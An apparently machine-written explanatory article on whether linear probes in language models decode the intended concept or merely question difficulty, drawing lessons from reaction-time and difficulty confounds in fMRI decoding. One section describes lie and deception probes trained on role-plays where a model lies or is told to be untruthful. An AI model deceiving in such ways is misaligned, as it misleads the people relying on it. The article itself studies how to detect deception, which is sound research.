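# Do probes in language models decode the concept or its difficulty? Lessons from confounds in brain-imaging decoding

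## Decoders, probes and confounds

Decoding tests what information a recording of brain activity contains. For example, a researcher records volunteers' brain activity while they look at pictures of faces and houses, then trains a classifier to predict from the recording alone which kind of picture they were seeing. Neuroscientists call this classifier a decoder. Language model researchers do the same with the numbers a model computes as it processes text, and call their classifier a probe. There are now probes for whether a sentence is true, whether a model's answer is right, and whether the model is lying. Both decoders and probes can score well by detecting something that is only correlated with the label. Right answers are almost always more common on easy questions, so a probe meant to detect whether an answer is right might instead detect whether the question is easy.

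Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, rebuilt a probe of this kind for a small reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The probe uses the model's internal state after the first four tokens (words or pieces of words) of its solution to a maths problem to predict whether the solution will be correct. The data covered 128 problems with 256 attempts at each. On attempts pooled from all the problems, the probe had an AUROC of 0.849, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An earlier paper had reported 0.84 for a similar probe. From this score alone, the internal state seems to reflect already how the particular attempt will go.

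Bulut then compared attempts only with other attempts at the same problem, using the 22 problems with enough successes and failures to do so. These problems account for 94% of all failures. The same probe now scored 0.496, so it had only been separating problems the model usually solves from problems it often fails. Bulut trained a second probe after subtracting each problem's average state. This probe detected a little information about the attempt itself, but its average score never rose above 0.556.

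### From scans and activations to a score

Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, explain brain-imaging decoding with an imaginary experiment. Volunteers look at striped patterns that tilt one way or the other while an fMRI scanner tracks blood oxygen in small cubes of their brain tissue, called voxels. The experimenter picks a region, here the primary visual cortex (V1), and treats each of its N voxels as one dimension of a space, so that every trial is a point in N dimensions. The experimenter then trains a linear classifier on part of the data to find a flat boundary between the two tilts, tests it on the rest, repeats this until every part has served once as test data, and averages the results. If the average beats chance, the brain activity for the two tilts differs in some way. This method is called multivariate pattern analysis (MVPA) because the classifier weighs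 all the voxels jointly, whereas univariate methods take each voxel alone or average over a whole region.

A probe has the same parts, with activations in place of voxels. At each layer and each token, a language model computes a vector of numbers, h. In Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, h has 2,048 entries. The probe has one weight for each entry, which together form a vector w, and a single offset b. It computes

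p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The product w·h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid converts the sum into a number p between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the label is "yes". Training adjusts w and b to minimize the average loss −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] over examples whose label y is known to be 1 or 0. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) gives the usual reason for using such a simple classifier, which is that it succeeds only if a flat boundary separates the two classes in activation space. A more flexible classifier might compute the answer itself.

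The formula is the same whatever the label means. *Breaking the Pre-Sampling Barrier* (2026) uses it for a probe whose label is "hard problem", and the arithmetic would not change if the label were "true statement". Geometrically, w is a direction in activation space, and the probe measures how far h lies along it. When the labels are true and false, people call w a truth direction, but that name is already an interpretation.

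With 2,048 weights and a few hundred examples, a probe can fit its training labels perfectly and still be useless on new data, so it has to be tested on held-out examples. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compresses the probe's 2,048 inputs to 16 before fitting. It then trains on four fifths of its 784 questions and tests on the remaining fifth, repeating this until each fifth has been tested once. If a model attempts the same question several times, all of those attempts should go on the same side of the split. Otherwise the probe can score well by recognising the question. Trying every layer and reporting the best one is a smaller problem, but Kazei warns that it slightly inflates the score even when there is no signal.

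Held-out testing protects against memorising but not against confounds, because if easy questions and right answers are correlated in the training data, they are correlated in the held-out fifth as well.

As for the score, accuracy (the share of cases the probe gets right) depends on where one sets the cut-off and on how common each label is. AUROC depends on neither. Draw one positive case and one negative case at random. AUROC is the chance that the positive case has the higher score S, with a tie counting as half:

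AUROC = P(S₊ > S₋) + ½ P(S₊ = S₋).

A value well below 0.5 means that the probe ranks the cases backwards, which is more informative than chance, if less welcome.

### What makes a variable a confound

*How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* (Snoek, Miletić and Scholte, 2018) defines a confound as a variable of no primary interest that correlates with the target and is encoded in the data. Suppose a decoder uses grey matter to distinguish people with schizophrenia from people without it. Schizophrenia is more common in men, and sex also affects grey matter, so the decoder may partly be detecting sex. If the researcher recruits the same proportion of men into both groups, sex is still encoded in the scans but no longer helps the decoder, because it doesn't correlate with the diagnosis. Nor can the decoder use the colour of the patients' folders, even if it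 correlates perfectly with the diagnosis, because the scans don't encode it.

What counts as a confound also depends on what the researcher wants to decode. Substance abuse is more common among people with schizophrenia and has its own effects on grey matter, so it is a confound when researchers decode schizophrenia from brain scans. If they wanted to decode substance abuse from the same scans, schizophrenia would be the confound.

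In language models, difficulty can be a confound because it correlates with correctness and can be decoded from the model's activations. The correlation holds by definition when difficulty means the model's own success rate, but is weaker when it means difficulty for people. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (Lugoloobi and Russell, 2025) reports that linear probes recover the human difficulty of maths competition problems with a rank correlation of about 0.88.

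Difficulty is one of several possible confounds. Kazei points out that if a test set combines well-known older facts with events from after the model's training cutoff, "correct" and "before the cutoff" become nearly the same label. A correctness probe can then do well by detecting that a question mentions 2025. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, list other shortcuts, such as a question's topic, since a model may be strong in science and weak in history, and its format, since a guess on a yes-or-no question has a 50% chance of being right. Snoek and colleagues recall that in brain imaging, reaction time confounded one attempt to decode which rule a person was following.

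### When a confound is welcome

Confounds matter little to someone who only wants good predictions. Hebart and Baker (2017), in *Deconstructing multivariate decoding for the study of brain function*, describe a 2006 competition in Pittsburgh that invited teams to predict from fMRI scans how people had perceived segments of film. The winners were data scientists who admitted to knowing little about the brain, and many of the voxels their classifier used lay in the ventricles, which are fluid-filled cavities. The most predictive signal may have been head movement and other bodily noise. The predictions were excellent but taught neuroscientists very little about how brains process films. The next year's competition had a separate neuroscience prize.

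Probes have a comparable use in routing. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict, before a model writes anything, whether it will solve a problem. They used the predictions to send each problem to a suitable model in a pool. On MATH, a standard set of competition problems, this matched the best single model at up to 70% lower cost. In routing, the probe is meant to decode difficulty.

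Problems arise when someone takes the same score as evidence about what the model represents, for example that it "knows" this answer is wrong. But prediction has a limit too. Hebart and Baker accept a non-neural signal for prediction only if it is present in all the relevant data. A probe that is meant to detect wrong answers but actually responds to hard questions will work on an ordinary mix of questions. If every question is equally hard, it can't separate wrong answers from right ones, and people probably most want a warning in such cases.

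### The decoder's dictum

Much of brain decoding rests on an inference that Ritchie and colleagues call the decoder's dictum: if we can decode information from patterns of neural activity, that is strong evidence that the patterns represent it. They think the dictum is false, but they first explain why it seemed reasonable. If the brain represents something in a pattern of activity, some other part of the brain must be able to read it out, plausibly by computing something like a weighted sum over neurons. A linear classifier also computes a weighted sum, so the brain could plausibly extract whatever the classifier can.

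A linear classifier can exploit any difference between the conditions, whether or not the brain uses that difference. The best examples come from the visual system, because neuroscientists know a good deal about what its regions do. Researchers can decode the tilt of a striped pattern from the primary visual cortex (V1), which does represent tilt. Yet nobody is sure why the decoding works, since a voxel is too coarse to resolve the columns of neurons that respond most strongly to different tilts. Possible explanations include chance differences in how voxels sample those columns, a bias in the way V1 maps the visual field, and responses to the edges of the stimulus.

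One study decoded motion with 86% accuracy in V1 but only 65% in V5/MT+, the region that specialises in motion. Anyone who ranked regions by decoding accuracy would wrongly conclude that V1 was the specialised one. A failure to decode something can also mislead. In some face-sensitive regions of the macaque brain, fMRI decoding could not recover whose face the monkey was seeing, although recordings from single neurons showed that those regions represent it strongly.

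Ritchie and colleagues agree that decoding results are better evidence when they also predict behaviour, but argue that limiting the dictum to such results is still not enough. A region can carry information that reliably correlates with what the brain uses and yet play no part in the behaviour.

The same doubts apply to probes. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) traces the general problem to the fact that probing tests what information activations carry, not whether the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, points out that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that later computation never uses. *Representation in large language models* (2025) adds, crediting Levinstein and Herrmann, that one can seldom know whether a probe has found the feature of interest or another feature that correlated with it in the training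 set.

Whether a model uses the information a probe decodes is a separate question from whether that information is the intended concept or only a correlate of it. A model might compute the difficulty of a question and rely on it heavily, perhaps to decide how long to reason. A probe trained on correctness might then decode difficulty rather than truth, even though the model does use the decoded information.

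### Several meanings of "truth" and of "difficulty"

Classifiers called "truthfulness probes" are trained on quite different labels. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) rebuilt eight published linear probes for truth, lies and deception, and describe the training data as the biggest difference between them.

Some probes learn statement truth, or whether a sentence given to the model is true. One of the eight probes is trained on simple sentences about cities and the meanings of Spanish words, both true and false, affirmed and negated. The model does not have to answer anything. Other probes, including those of Bulut, Kazei, and Lugoloobi and colleagues, learn answer correctness, or whether the model's own answer is right according to an external answer key.

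Deception probes are trained to detect whether a model is behaving honestly or deceptively. One training set puts the model in role-plays where a character has a concrete reason to lie. Another presents true scientific statements, each once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be untruthful. Only the instruction varies, so the probe cannot have relied on a difference between true and false sentences.

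Difficulty confounds some of these labels more than others. For statement truth, a researcher can write a true and a false sentence about the same fact, which makes it fairly easy to match their difficulty. For deception, the same question can appear in both the honest and deceptive conditions, and obedience to the instruction seems a likelier confound. Answer correctness is the most vulnerable to difficulty because wrong answers come mostly from hard questions. Having the model attempt each question many times can reduce this problem by producing right and wrong answers to the same question.

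Whether an answer is correct also needs to be distinguished from whether the model judges it correct. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) has a model answer a question and then asks it whether it believes the answer is correct. In one example, the model gives 14 × 14 as 197 and then assigns a probability of 0.86 to "Yes", so it judges its answer correct even though the answer key marks it wrong. Because correctness and self-judgement usually agree, a probe for one can easily be mistaken for a probe for the other.

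"Difficulty" is at least as loose a word, and researchers measure it in several ways:

- Human success. Ding, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Easy2Hard-Bench*, start from the share of students who solved each problem in American maths competitions, or from player ratings on programming and chess sites. For the competitions they use item response theory, which in its simplest form sets a person's chance of solving an item at sigmoid(ability − difficulty).
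- Other models' success. For three further sets of questions, Ding and colleagues apply the same theory to the results of thousands of language models on a public leaderboard.
- The model's own success rate. Lugoloobi and colleagues let a model answer each question repeatedly, 50 times for the smaller models and 5 for the largest, and take the fraction of right answers. They also use yes-or-no versions, such as whether the most frequent answer is right.
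- Properties of the question. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) uses school grade, the question's length and the number of reasoning steps, among others.

A question's difficulty for people can differ greatly from its difficulty for a model. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) treated 21 models as a class of students sitting human exams. Of the third of questions that people find hardest, 70.4% were solved by more than 90% of the models. Controlling for human difficulty may therefore do very little to control for the model's own difficulty.

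### Two hundred questions

Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones, once each, and gets 90 of the easy ones and 30 of the hard ones right. Suppose also that a probe trained to predict whether each answer is correct detects only whether the question is easy or hard. It then gives every easy question the same high score and every hard question the same low score.

Its accuracy is 80%. It predicts "right" for every easy question, which is correct 90 times, and "wrong" for every hard one, which is correct 70 times, or 160 out of 200 in total. Always predicting "right" would give 60%.

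For the AUROC, match each of the 120 right answers with each of the 80 wrong ones, which gives 9,600 pairs.

| Right answer to | Wrong answer to | Pairs | Probe's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| an easy question | a hard question | 90 × 70 = 6,300 | correct |
| a hard question | an easy question | 30 × 10 = 300 | backwards |
| a question of the same level | a question of the same level | 90 × 10 + 30 × 70 = 3,000 | tie |

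With ties at half, that is (6,300 + 1,500) / 9,600 = 0.8125, or about 0.81. Published probes for the outcome of a model's reasoning report values from 0.79 to 0.95, by Bulut's account, so this one could go straight into a paper. Now look at the easy questions alone. Every pair is a tie, and the AUROC is 0.5. The same holds for the hard ones. (Accuracy would hide this: it stands at 90% among the easy questions and 70% among the hard, exactly what one gets by giving the same answer every time.)

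Bulut writes the general relation as

AUROC(pooled) = λ · AUROC(within) + (1 − λ) · AUROC(between),

where λ is the share of right–wrong pairs that come from the same group. Here the groups are the two levels, λ is 3,000/9,600 or 0.3125, the within part is 0.5, and the between part is 6,300/6,600, about 0.955. All of the probe's success comes from the between part.

Two levels are a crude measure of difficulty, though. Some easy questions are easier than others, so a probe that detected finer differences in difficulty would score above 0.5 even among the easy ones, without any information about the particular answer. Only repeated attempts at the same question hold its difficulty fixed. Bulut therefore groups attempts by problem, and any score that depends only on the problem gets exactly 0.5 within each group. When a study has just one attempt per problem, λ is zero, and the pooled AUROC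 consists entirely of comparisons between different problems.

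## Reaction time and difficulty in brain-imaging decoding

A well-known case of a brain-imaging decoder apparently picking up a confound comes from research on task rules. A task rule maps stimuli to responses, and people can switch rules at will. Under one rule, a volunteer might press the left button for a picture of furniture and the right button for a picture of a musical instrument, and under the other rule do the reverse. Both rules use the same pictures and buttons, so if a decoder can identify the rule from brain activity, that activity seems to carry fairly abstract information.

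Neuroscientists have looked for such rules in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, because it helps with planning and control, and they seemed to find them there through decoding. In *Multi-voxel coding of stimuli, rules, and responses in human frontoparietal cortex*, Woolgar, Thompson and colleagues reported that the rule was the most strongly represented feature of a simple task, and that a lateral frontal region coded it.

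### A result that vanished

Todd, Nystrom and Cohen (2013), in *Confounds in multivariate pattern analysis*, collected new fMRI data on task rules and analysed them in two ways. The univariate analysis estimated how strongly each person's brain responded under each rule, took the difference, and tested whether the average difference across people differed from zero. It found no significant difference in the prefrontal cortex. The multivariate analysis trained a separate decoder for each person and tested whether the average accuracy was above chance, which it was in prefrontal regions.

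Other laboratories had reported the same combination of results. The standard explanation was that the two rules produce the same overall amount of activity but distribute it differently across voxels, and that only a multivariate method is sensitive enough to detect the difference.

Todd and colleagues then examined reaction time. Neither rule was slower across the whole group, but individual participants were often faster with one rule, and which rule that was varied from person to person. When they used linear regression to control for these individual differences, they could no longer decode the rule from prefrontal activity.

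This led them to ask whether the earlier reports had found rules at all, or only reaction time, difficulty or some other variable of no interest. They were criticising the inference that Ritchie and colleagues later called the decoder's dictum. The pseudonymous blogger Neuroskeptic, in *fMRI*, quotes them as objecting to claims of the form "Brain region A represents information X", but not to the claim that a region can predict a behaviour.

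Even for this dataset, it is not quite settled what information the decoders used. Suppose someone has a weaker grip on rule B and is slower with it for that reason. Their reaction time is then partly a result of how their brain represents the rule, so regressing out reaction time also removes some of the real signal. If a decoder fails after this correction, it may have relied only on reaction time, or the correction may have removed real information about the rule.

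### Why the confound cancels in one analysis and not in the other

Neuroskeptic illustrates the problem with volunteers who imagine apples and bananas. Perhaps some find apples easier to imagine and others find bananas easier, depending on which they had for breakfast. Many brain areas are more active when people concentrate hard. In such an area, activity will differ between the two fruits in almost every volunteer, even though the area has nothing to do with fruit.

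For the rule experiment, let d be one participant's difference in average activity between rule A and rule B. Suppose that a region responds only to how long the person takes. Then

d = k · (RT_A − RT_B),

where RT_A and RT_B are that participant's mean reaction times under the two rules, and k is the extra activity per extra second. Take 20 participants, of whom 10 are slower on rule A and 10 are slower on rule B by the same amount. Let the difference in activity be half a standard deviation of the noise from trial to trial.

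The decoder for each participant sees only that participant's trials. For someone who is slower on rule A, it learns that high activity means rule A. For someone who is slower on rule B, it learns that high activity means rule B. If the noise follows a normal distribution and both rules are equally common, the best possible cut-off gives an accuracy of

Φ(|d| / 2),

where d is in units of the noise and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With |d| = 0.5 this is Φ(0.25), or about 60%.

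| Participants | Activity under A minus activity under B | Decoding accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 who are slower on rule A | +0.5 | 60% |
| 10 who are slower on rule B | −0.5 | 60% |
| Average of all 20 | 0 | 60% |

The univariate analysis averages d across participants, so positive and negative values cancel. The multivariate analysis averages decoding accuracy, which depends only on the absolute value of d. Apart from sampling noise, no participant's accuracy can fall below 50% to offset another's above it. An average of 60% would be considered a good result in this field. *Domain general frontoparietal regions show modality-dependent coding of auditory and visual rules* (2025), for example, reports decoding visual rules at 58.4% and auditory rules at 57.4%.

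This also undermines counterbalancing, a standard precaution in experimental design. For example, a red cue might signal rule A and a blue cue rule B for half of the participants, with the colours swapped for the other half. In a univariate group analysis, any difference in response to the two colours averages out. But each participant's decoder can still distinguish red from blue, so it will appear to decode the rule. Todd and colleagues argue more generally that balancing a confound across the group protects an analysis only if the analysis keeps the sign of each person's effect.

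Multivariate analysis discards the sign of the difference between rules because, if the brain does represent rules in fine patterns across voxels, those patterns probably differ from person to person. A voxel that responds more to rule A in one brain may respond more to rule B in another, so averaging signed differences across people would cancel the real patterns along with the confounds. But discarding the sign also means that confounds that differ from person to person no longer cancel.

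In Neuroskeptic's example, people differ in which task they find hard, but the region responds to difficulty in the same way in everyone. The sign of d can also differ between people because the sign of k does. Nakuci, Yeon and colleagues (2024), in *Behavior can be decoded across the cortex when individual differences are considered*, had 50 volunteers judge whether a cloud contained more red or blue dots, about 700 times each. They divided the cortex into 200 regions, averaged all the voxels in each region, and used that one number to predict the reaction time on each trial. In many regions, higher activity went with fast responses in some people and slow responses in others. A second dataset, with 36 people and a different task, gave the same result. So even if everyone were slower on rule A, a region's difference in activity could still be near zero when averaged across people, while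 each person's decoder succeeded.

Nakuci and colleagues could decode reaction time from 90% of the regions in individuals but from only 12% in the group analysis. The gap arises mostly because the 90% counts every region that worked in at least one of the 50 people. Cancelling signs are not the main cause, because the group analysis averaged prediction scores, which have no sign. The 12% is mildly reassuring, because a confound that only a few participants have may be too weak on average to produce a positive group result.

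Most probing studies have no group of participants, so opposite effects cannot cancel across people. The same problem can arise, however, if researchers train a separate probe on each of several language models and average the accuracies. The true statements in a dataset may be easier for one model and the false ones easier for another. Both probes could then succeed by detecting difficulty, and checking that true and false statements are equally hard on average across the models would not reveal this.

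### The reply

Woolgar, Golland and Bode (2014), in *Coping with confounds in multivoxel pattern analysis*, accepted the argument about signs and asked how much it matters in practice. They compared two ways of removing the effect of reaction time when decoding rules from their own data. Reaction time made a negligible difference, and the details of how they modelled it did not affect the results.

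Both teams decoded rules and controlled for reaction time. Decoding disappeared in Todd and colleagues' dataset but barely changed in Woolgar and colleagues'. Reaction time can therefore account for a successful rule decoder, but it doesn't always. Neither result settles whether it does so in other studies, including earlier ones, and two datasets are too few to estimate how common the problem is, so researchers have to control for reaction time in their own data.

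The two teams differ mainly in emphasis. Woolgar and colleagues argue that multivariate analysis is less specific because it is more sensitive, since it detects anything that differs between the conditions. They think this calls for more care in design and interpretation, but not for a return to a less sensitive method.

Going back to univariate analysis would not remove the confound, because reaction-time effects cancel out only when they run in opposite directions in different people. When nearly everyone is slower in the same condition, the effects add up. *Neural Congruency Effects in the Multi-Source Interference Task Vanish in Healthy Youth* (2013) examines a task in which distracting information on the screen sometimes conflicts with the correct response. People are slower on those trials, and a region in the middle of the frontal lobe is more active, which had led many researchers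 to conclude that the region detects conflict. When the experimenters compared only conflicting and non-conflicting trials with matched reaction times, they found no difference in that region's activity. They acknowledge that they could have missed a small effect. But the difference was significantly smaller in the matched trials than in a comparison subsample, so reaction time explained at least part of it.

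### How reaction time gets into the scan

An fMRI scanner tracks changes in blood oxygen that build up and fade over many seconds after neurons fire. Yarkoni (2010), in *time-on-task effects in fMRI research*, works out what follows if these changes add up roughly linearly over time. Most fMRI studies assume they do, and according to Yarkoni, a very large part of the literature would be in doubt if they did not.

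Let h(t) be the blood-oxygen response to a very short burst of activity. Neural activity n(s) then produces the signal

signal(t) = ∫ n(s) h(t − s) ds.

If the activity has a constant strength a and lasts for a time D that is short compared with the duration of h, the integral is approximately a · D · h(t), so strength and duration affect the signal only through their product. Neurons active at strength 1 for 1.2 seconds produce nearly the same signal as neurons active at strength 1.2 for one second. Both signals are about 20% larger than the signal from strength 1 for one second.

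If a region does the same thing under two rules but for longer under one, the scan will therefore show more activity for the slower rule. fMRI analyses often ignore reaction time, even though it affects the fMRI signal and is often the main measurement in cognitive psychology. Some researchers call this a response-time paradox.

In *BOLD correlates of trial-by-trial reaction time variability in gray and white matter* (2009), Yarkoni and four colleagues report an analysis of five fMRI datasets with different tasks. Activation in lateral and medial frontal regions rose linearly with reaction time, and researchers had been decoding rules from broadly the same regions. The response also started later in many regions on slow trials, so a decoder might pick up reaction time from the signal's timing as well as its size. Even the white matter, which consists mainly of the fibres that connect neurons,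 showed an effect.

Activations in a language model do not have this particular problem. A standard model runs the same number of layers for every token, so a hard question can't make the activations at one token last longer. If a probe can decode difficulty from a single token, the information must be there for some other reason.

### Checks in later decoding studies

For a long time, few imaging studies of any kind accounted for reaction time. *BOLD Correlates of Trial-by-Trial Reaction Time Variability in Gray and White Matter* cites a survey of 170 fMRI studies in which only 9% had modelled it, although many researchers excluded trials with wrong answers. Several later decoding papers include a check for reaction time, but the checks differ in what they can rule out.

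The weakest check is to show that the conditions have the same average reaction time. In *Outcome contingency selectively affects the neural coding of outcomes*, Wisniewski, Forstmann and Brass (2019) let people choose on each trial between two mappings from pictures to buttons. They found strong evidence that mean reaction times did not differ between the mappings and concluded that both were equally difficult. That conclusion is reasonable for the group, but equal averages can hide a confound at the individual level, as they did in Todd and colleagues' experiment.

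A stronger check is to remove reaction time from the data before decoding. Wisniewski and colleagues did this when they decoded whether a participant had just received a high or a low reward. Average accuracy was about 60.5%, and the correction did not strongly affect the result.

Other researchers build reaction time into the model that turns the raw scan into one activity estimate per condition. *Interpreting response time effects in functional imaging studies* (2014) describes two ways to do this. Researchers can model each trial's activity as lasting as long as the reaction time, or they can add reaction time as an extra predictor. *Domain general frontoparietal regions show modality-dependent coding of auditory and visual rules* uses the first method, modelling each event as lasting from the end of the final stimulus until the response.

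This correction works if the neurons are active for the whole of that time. If a region instead responds with a burst of fixed length, the correction can create the problem it is meant to solve. Suppose the burst produces a signal of 1 on every trial. A model that predicts 1.0 on a one-second trial and 1.2 on a 1.2-second trial will estimate the activity at 1.0 and 0.83. The estimates now depend on reaction time although the signal did not, and a decoder could use that difference. This is a reason to try more than one method, as Woolgar and colleagues did.

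Experimenters can also test whether a region carries information about reaction time at all. *Decomposing Cognitive Processes in the mPFC during Self-Thinking* (2025) used activity in the medial prefrontal cortex to decode whether people were making judgements about themselves or about someone else. Judgements about the self took longer, so the experimenters sorted the same blocks of trials into fast and slow ones and trained a classifier to tell these apart. Its accuracy was 51.71%, not significantly above chance, while the classifier for self and other reached 63.14%. A search across the whole brain found no area that distinguished fast blocks from slow ones. This test is direct and easy to understand, but it relies on a null result. It could miss a weak reaction-time signal, although a signal that weak would not easily explain an accuracy of 63%.

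*Hierarchical Representation of Multistep Tasks in Multiple-Demand and Default Mode Networks* (2020) controls for reaction time by including it as a predictor alongside the variables of interest. For each pair of conditions, the researchers measured how different the brain patterns were and tried to predict this from whether the task differed, whether the step within the task differed, and how far apart the reaction times were. Reaction time explained no variance of its own in either of the two brain networks they studied, and the main findings remained when they included it.

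Each of these studies that tested whether reaction time affected the decoding itself found little or no effect, which supports Woolgar and colleagues. But the studies probably make the confound look rarer than it is, because researchers whose main finding disappears when they control for reaction time have less to publish. Todd and colleagues are unusual in having published a paper about such a disappearance.

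### Difficulty that reaction time does not capture

A decoding result can pass a reaction-time check and still reflect difficulty. Hard items usually take longer, but people can also choose to trade speed for accuracy. On the same task, someone who takes more time over a response is more likely to get it right. A slow response may therefore mean that the item was hard or that the person was being careful. Two people may also take the same time over an item that requires far more effort from one of them.

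Na, Bi and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of task difficulty on blood-oxygen-level-dependent signal*, varied difficulty directly. Volunteers saw a cloud of moving dots for a fifth of a second and judged whether it was drifting clockwise or anticlockwise of a reference direction. The judgement was harder when the angle between the two directions was smaller. In the experiment with four angles, when trials of the same difficulty were grouped in blocks, accuracy was 57.5% at 3°, 74.5% at 9°, 85.1% at 15° and 96.0% at 80°.

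Na and colleagues examined seven visual regions, including one in the parietal lobe, and 42 other locations that earlier studies had linked to difficulty. Average activity did not differ significantly between difficulty levels in any of them. But in all seven visual regions, patterns of activity across voxels were more similar between two blocks of the same difficulty than between two blocks of different difficulty.

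So matching conditions on average activity does not remove difficulty from the patterns. Difficulty could still be driving the decoder even when easy and hard items produce the same overall response. Todd and colleagues had found the same combination of a null univariate result and a positive multivariate one for rules, but here the decodable variable is difficulty itself.

The pattern analysis by Na and colleagues may instead have picked up something that goes along with difficulty. The angle that made the task hard was also a property of the stimulus. Na and colleagues kept the displays nearly the same across the harder levels, but parts of the visual system specialise in motion and may have responded to the direction of the dots. Differences in attention could also explain the result. The analysis used only data in which trials of the same difficulty came in blocks, and Na and colleagues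 point out that people may attend more closely during a hard block than an easy one. When easy and hard trials are mixed, people can't prepare for the next one, so attention should be about equal. The few hints of a difficulty effect on average activity, in the superior and inferior frontal gyri, also appeared only with blocks.

Some older evidence supports separating attention from difficulty. Na and colleagues recount a study of single neurons in V4, a visual area of the monkey brain, in which the neurons responded more strongly and more selectively when the task was harder. The experimenters traced the change to the monkeys' increased attention rather than to the difficulty of the discrimination. This matters for decoding because attention can vary when difficulty doesn't. Similarly, Wisniewski and colleagues point out that a high reward may change how closely people attend or how they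 prepare their next movement, and a decoder trained on reward could detect either. They note that regressing out reaction time deals with only some of these possibilities. The interference study from 2013 lists sustained attention, bodily arousal and mental effort as other possible reasons that frontal activity increases with reaction time.

The most direct recent evidence on effort comes from Yoshida, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Decision processes underlying effort avoidance and their relationship with metacognition*. They used EEG, which tracks electrical activity at the scalp from one hundredth of a second to the next, and so avoids the difficulty in fMRI of separating how long activity lasts from how strong it is. On each trial, a cue told the volunteer how many points were on offer and how hard the task would be, and the volunteer accepted or declined. The task was to count dots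 and say whether their number was odd or even, with more dots in harder tasks. On average, volunteers accepted 96% of the easy offers and 50% of the hard ones.

The experiment used nine kinds of offer, combining three levels of reward with three of difficulty. For each pair of offers, Yoshida and colleagues measured how well a classifier could distinguish the EEG patterns. From 120 to 1,020 milliseconds after the cue appeared, offers that differed more in difficulty were easier to tell apart, even when the researchers controlled statistically for differences in reaction time. The same relation held for reward from 140 to 300 milliseconds. Differences in average reaction time between the offers therefore do not explain the difficulty signal.

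Movement was a partial confound. Yoshida and colleagues trained a classifier to tell which of two keys people pressed in the counting task, then applied it to the decision to accept or decline, which used the same keys. It predicted the decision from activity 840 to 980 milliseconds after the cue, around the time people responded. A decoder for the decision is therefore partly detecting the finger movement late in the trial.

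The cue showed difficulty as one, two or three dots, so an early "difficulty" signal could also be a visual response to the number of dots. The researchers tested whether colour could explain the reward signal, but that test cannot rule out a response to the dots. Everyone saw the same cues, but people differed in how much they valued each combination of reward and difficulty. From about 600 milliseconds, a volunteer's brain patterns matched that person's own ratings better than they matched other people's, which a response to the picture alone could not produce. However, the ratings do not isolate effort, because they also reflect reward.

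## Direct evidence that language models encode difficulty

Difficulty can confound a probe's results only if the model's activations encode it and it correlates with the label. The first condition is easy to establish for language models, at least in mathematics. The second depends on the label and on how the researcher built the dataset.

### Difficulty in the activations

Lugoloobi and Russell tested 60 open models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. They took 500 questions from each of three sets in Easy2Hard-Bench and recorded each model's activations just after the end of the question, before the model began its answer. Linear probes then predicted the difficulty scores of held-out questions. The best rank correlation was 0.88 for maths competition problems, whose scores come from students' results, and 0.81 for programming problems, whose scores also come from people. It was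 only 0.58 for GSM8K, a set of school word problems whose scores come from how well other models did.

Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that language models encode difficulty for people better than difficulty for language models. But the two kinds of difficulty scores come from different questions. School word problems probably vary less in difficulty than competition problems, and a narrower range alone lowers a correlation.

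Small models did nearly as well as large ones. On the competition problems, every model scored at least 0.82, including some with half a billion parameters. Models that small presumably fail most of these problems, so a model's activations can show how hard a problem is for people even when the model is far from solving it.

Lugoloobi and colleagues later compared the two kinds of difficulty on the same competition problems. They trained probes on 640 problems, used 160 more to choose the layer and other settings, and tested once on 2,975. They also trained two simple predictors that use only the text. One uses the number of words in the question, and the other uses TF-IDF, which weights each word in the question more heavily if it is rare in other questions. The table gives rank correlations, and its last three rows show one model at three settings for how long it reasons.

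| Model | Human difficulty: probe | TF-IDF | Word count | Own success rate: probe | TF-IDF | Word count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

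The probes recover human difficulty much better than the model's own success rate, but some of that gap comes from noise in the success-rate labels, which no probe can predict. Lugoloobi and colleagues estimated GPT-OSS-20B's success rate from five attempts per question. If the true rate is 80%, that estimate has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 5), or about 18 percentage points. With the 50 attempts they gave the smaller models, it would be about 6 points. And if longer reasoning brings most success rates close to 100%, the questions differ less in success rate and are harder to rank, so the fall from 0.58 to 0.40 need not mean that the activations have lost information.

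A yes-or-no version of the task gives some support for this. Here the probe predicted whether the most frequent of five answers would be right, on several sets of maths problems. The linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 at the low setting to 0.64 at the high one, but a small neural network trained on the same activations still reached 0.76. (The network did not help with the success rate itself, where it fell to 0.11.)

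The two kinds of difficulty partly overlap. The probe's predictions of GPT-OSS-20B's own success correlate with human difficulty at about 0.65 at the low setting and 0.45 at the high setting, and they predict the model's failures better than the human scores do. Difficulty for the model is a more serious confound for a correctness probe than difficulty for humans, because it is more closely tied to the label.

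### How much of the signal is topic and wording

TF-IDF does not encode word order, let alone the mathematics, yet it still reaches 0.72 to 0.74 for human difficulty. Much of what the probes detect may therefore be vocabulary.

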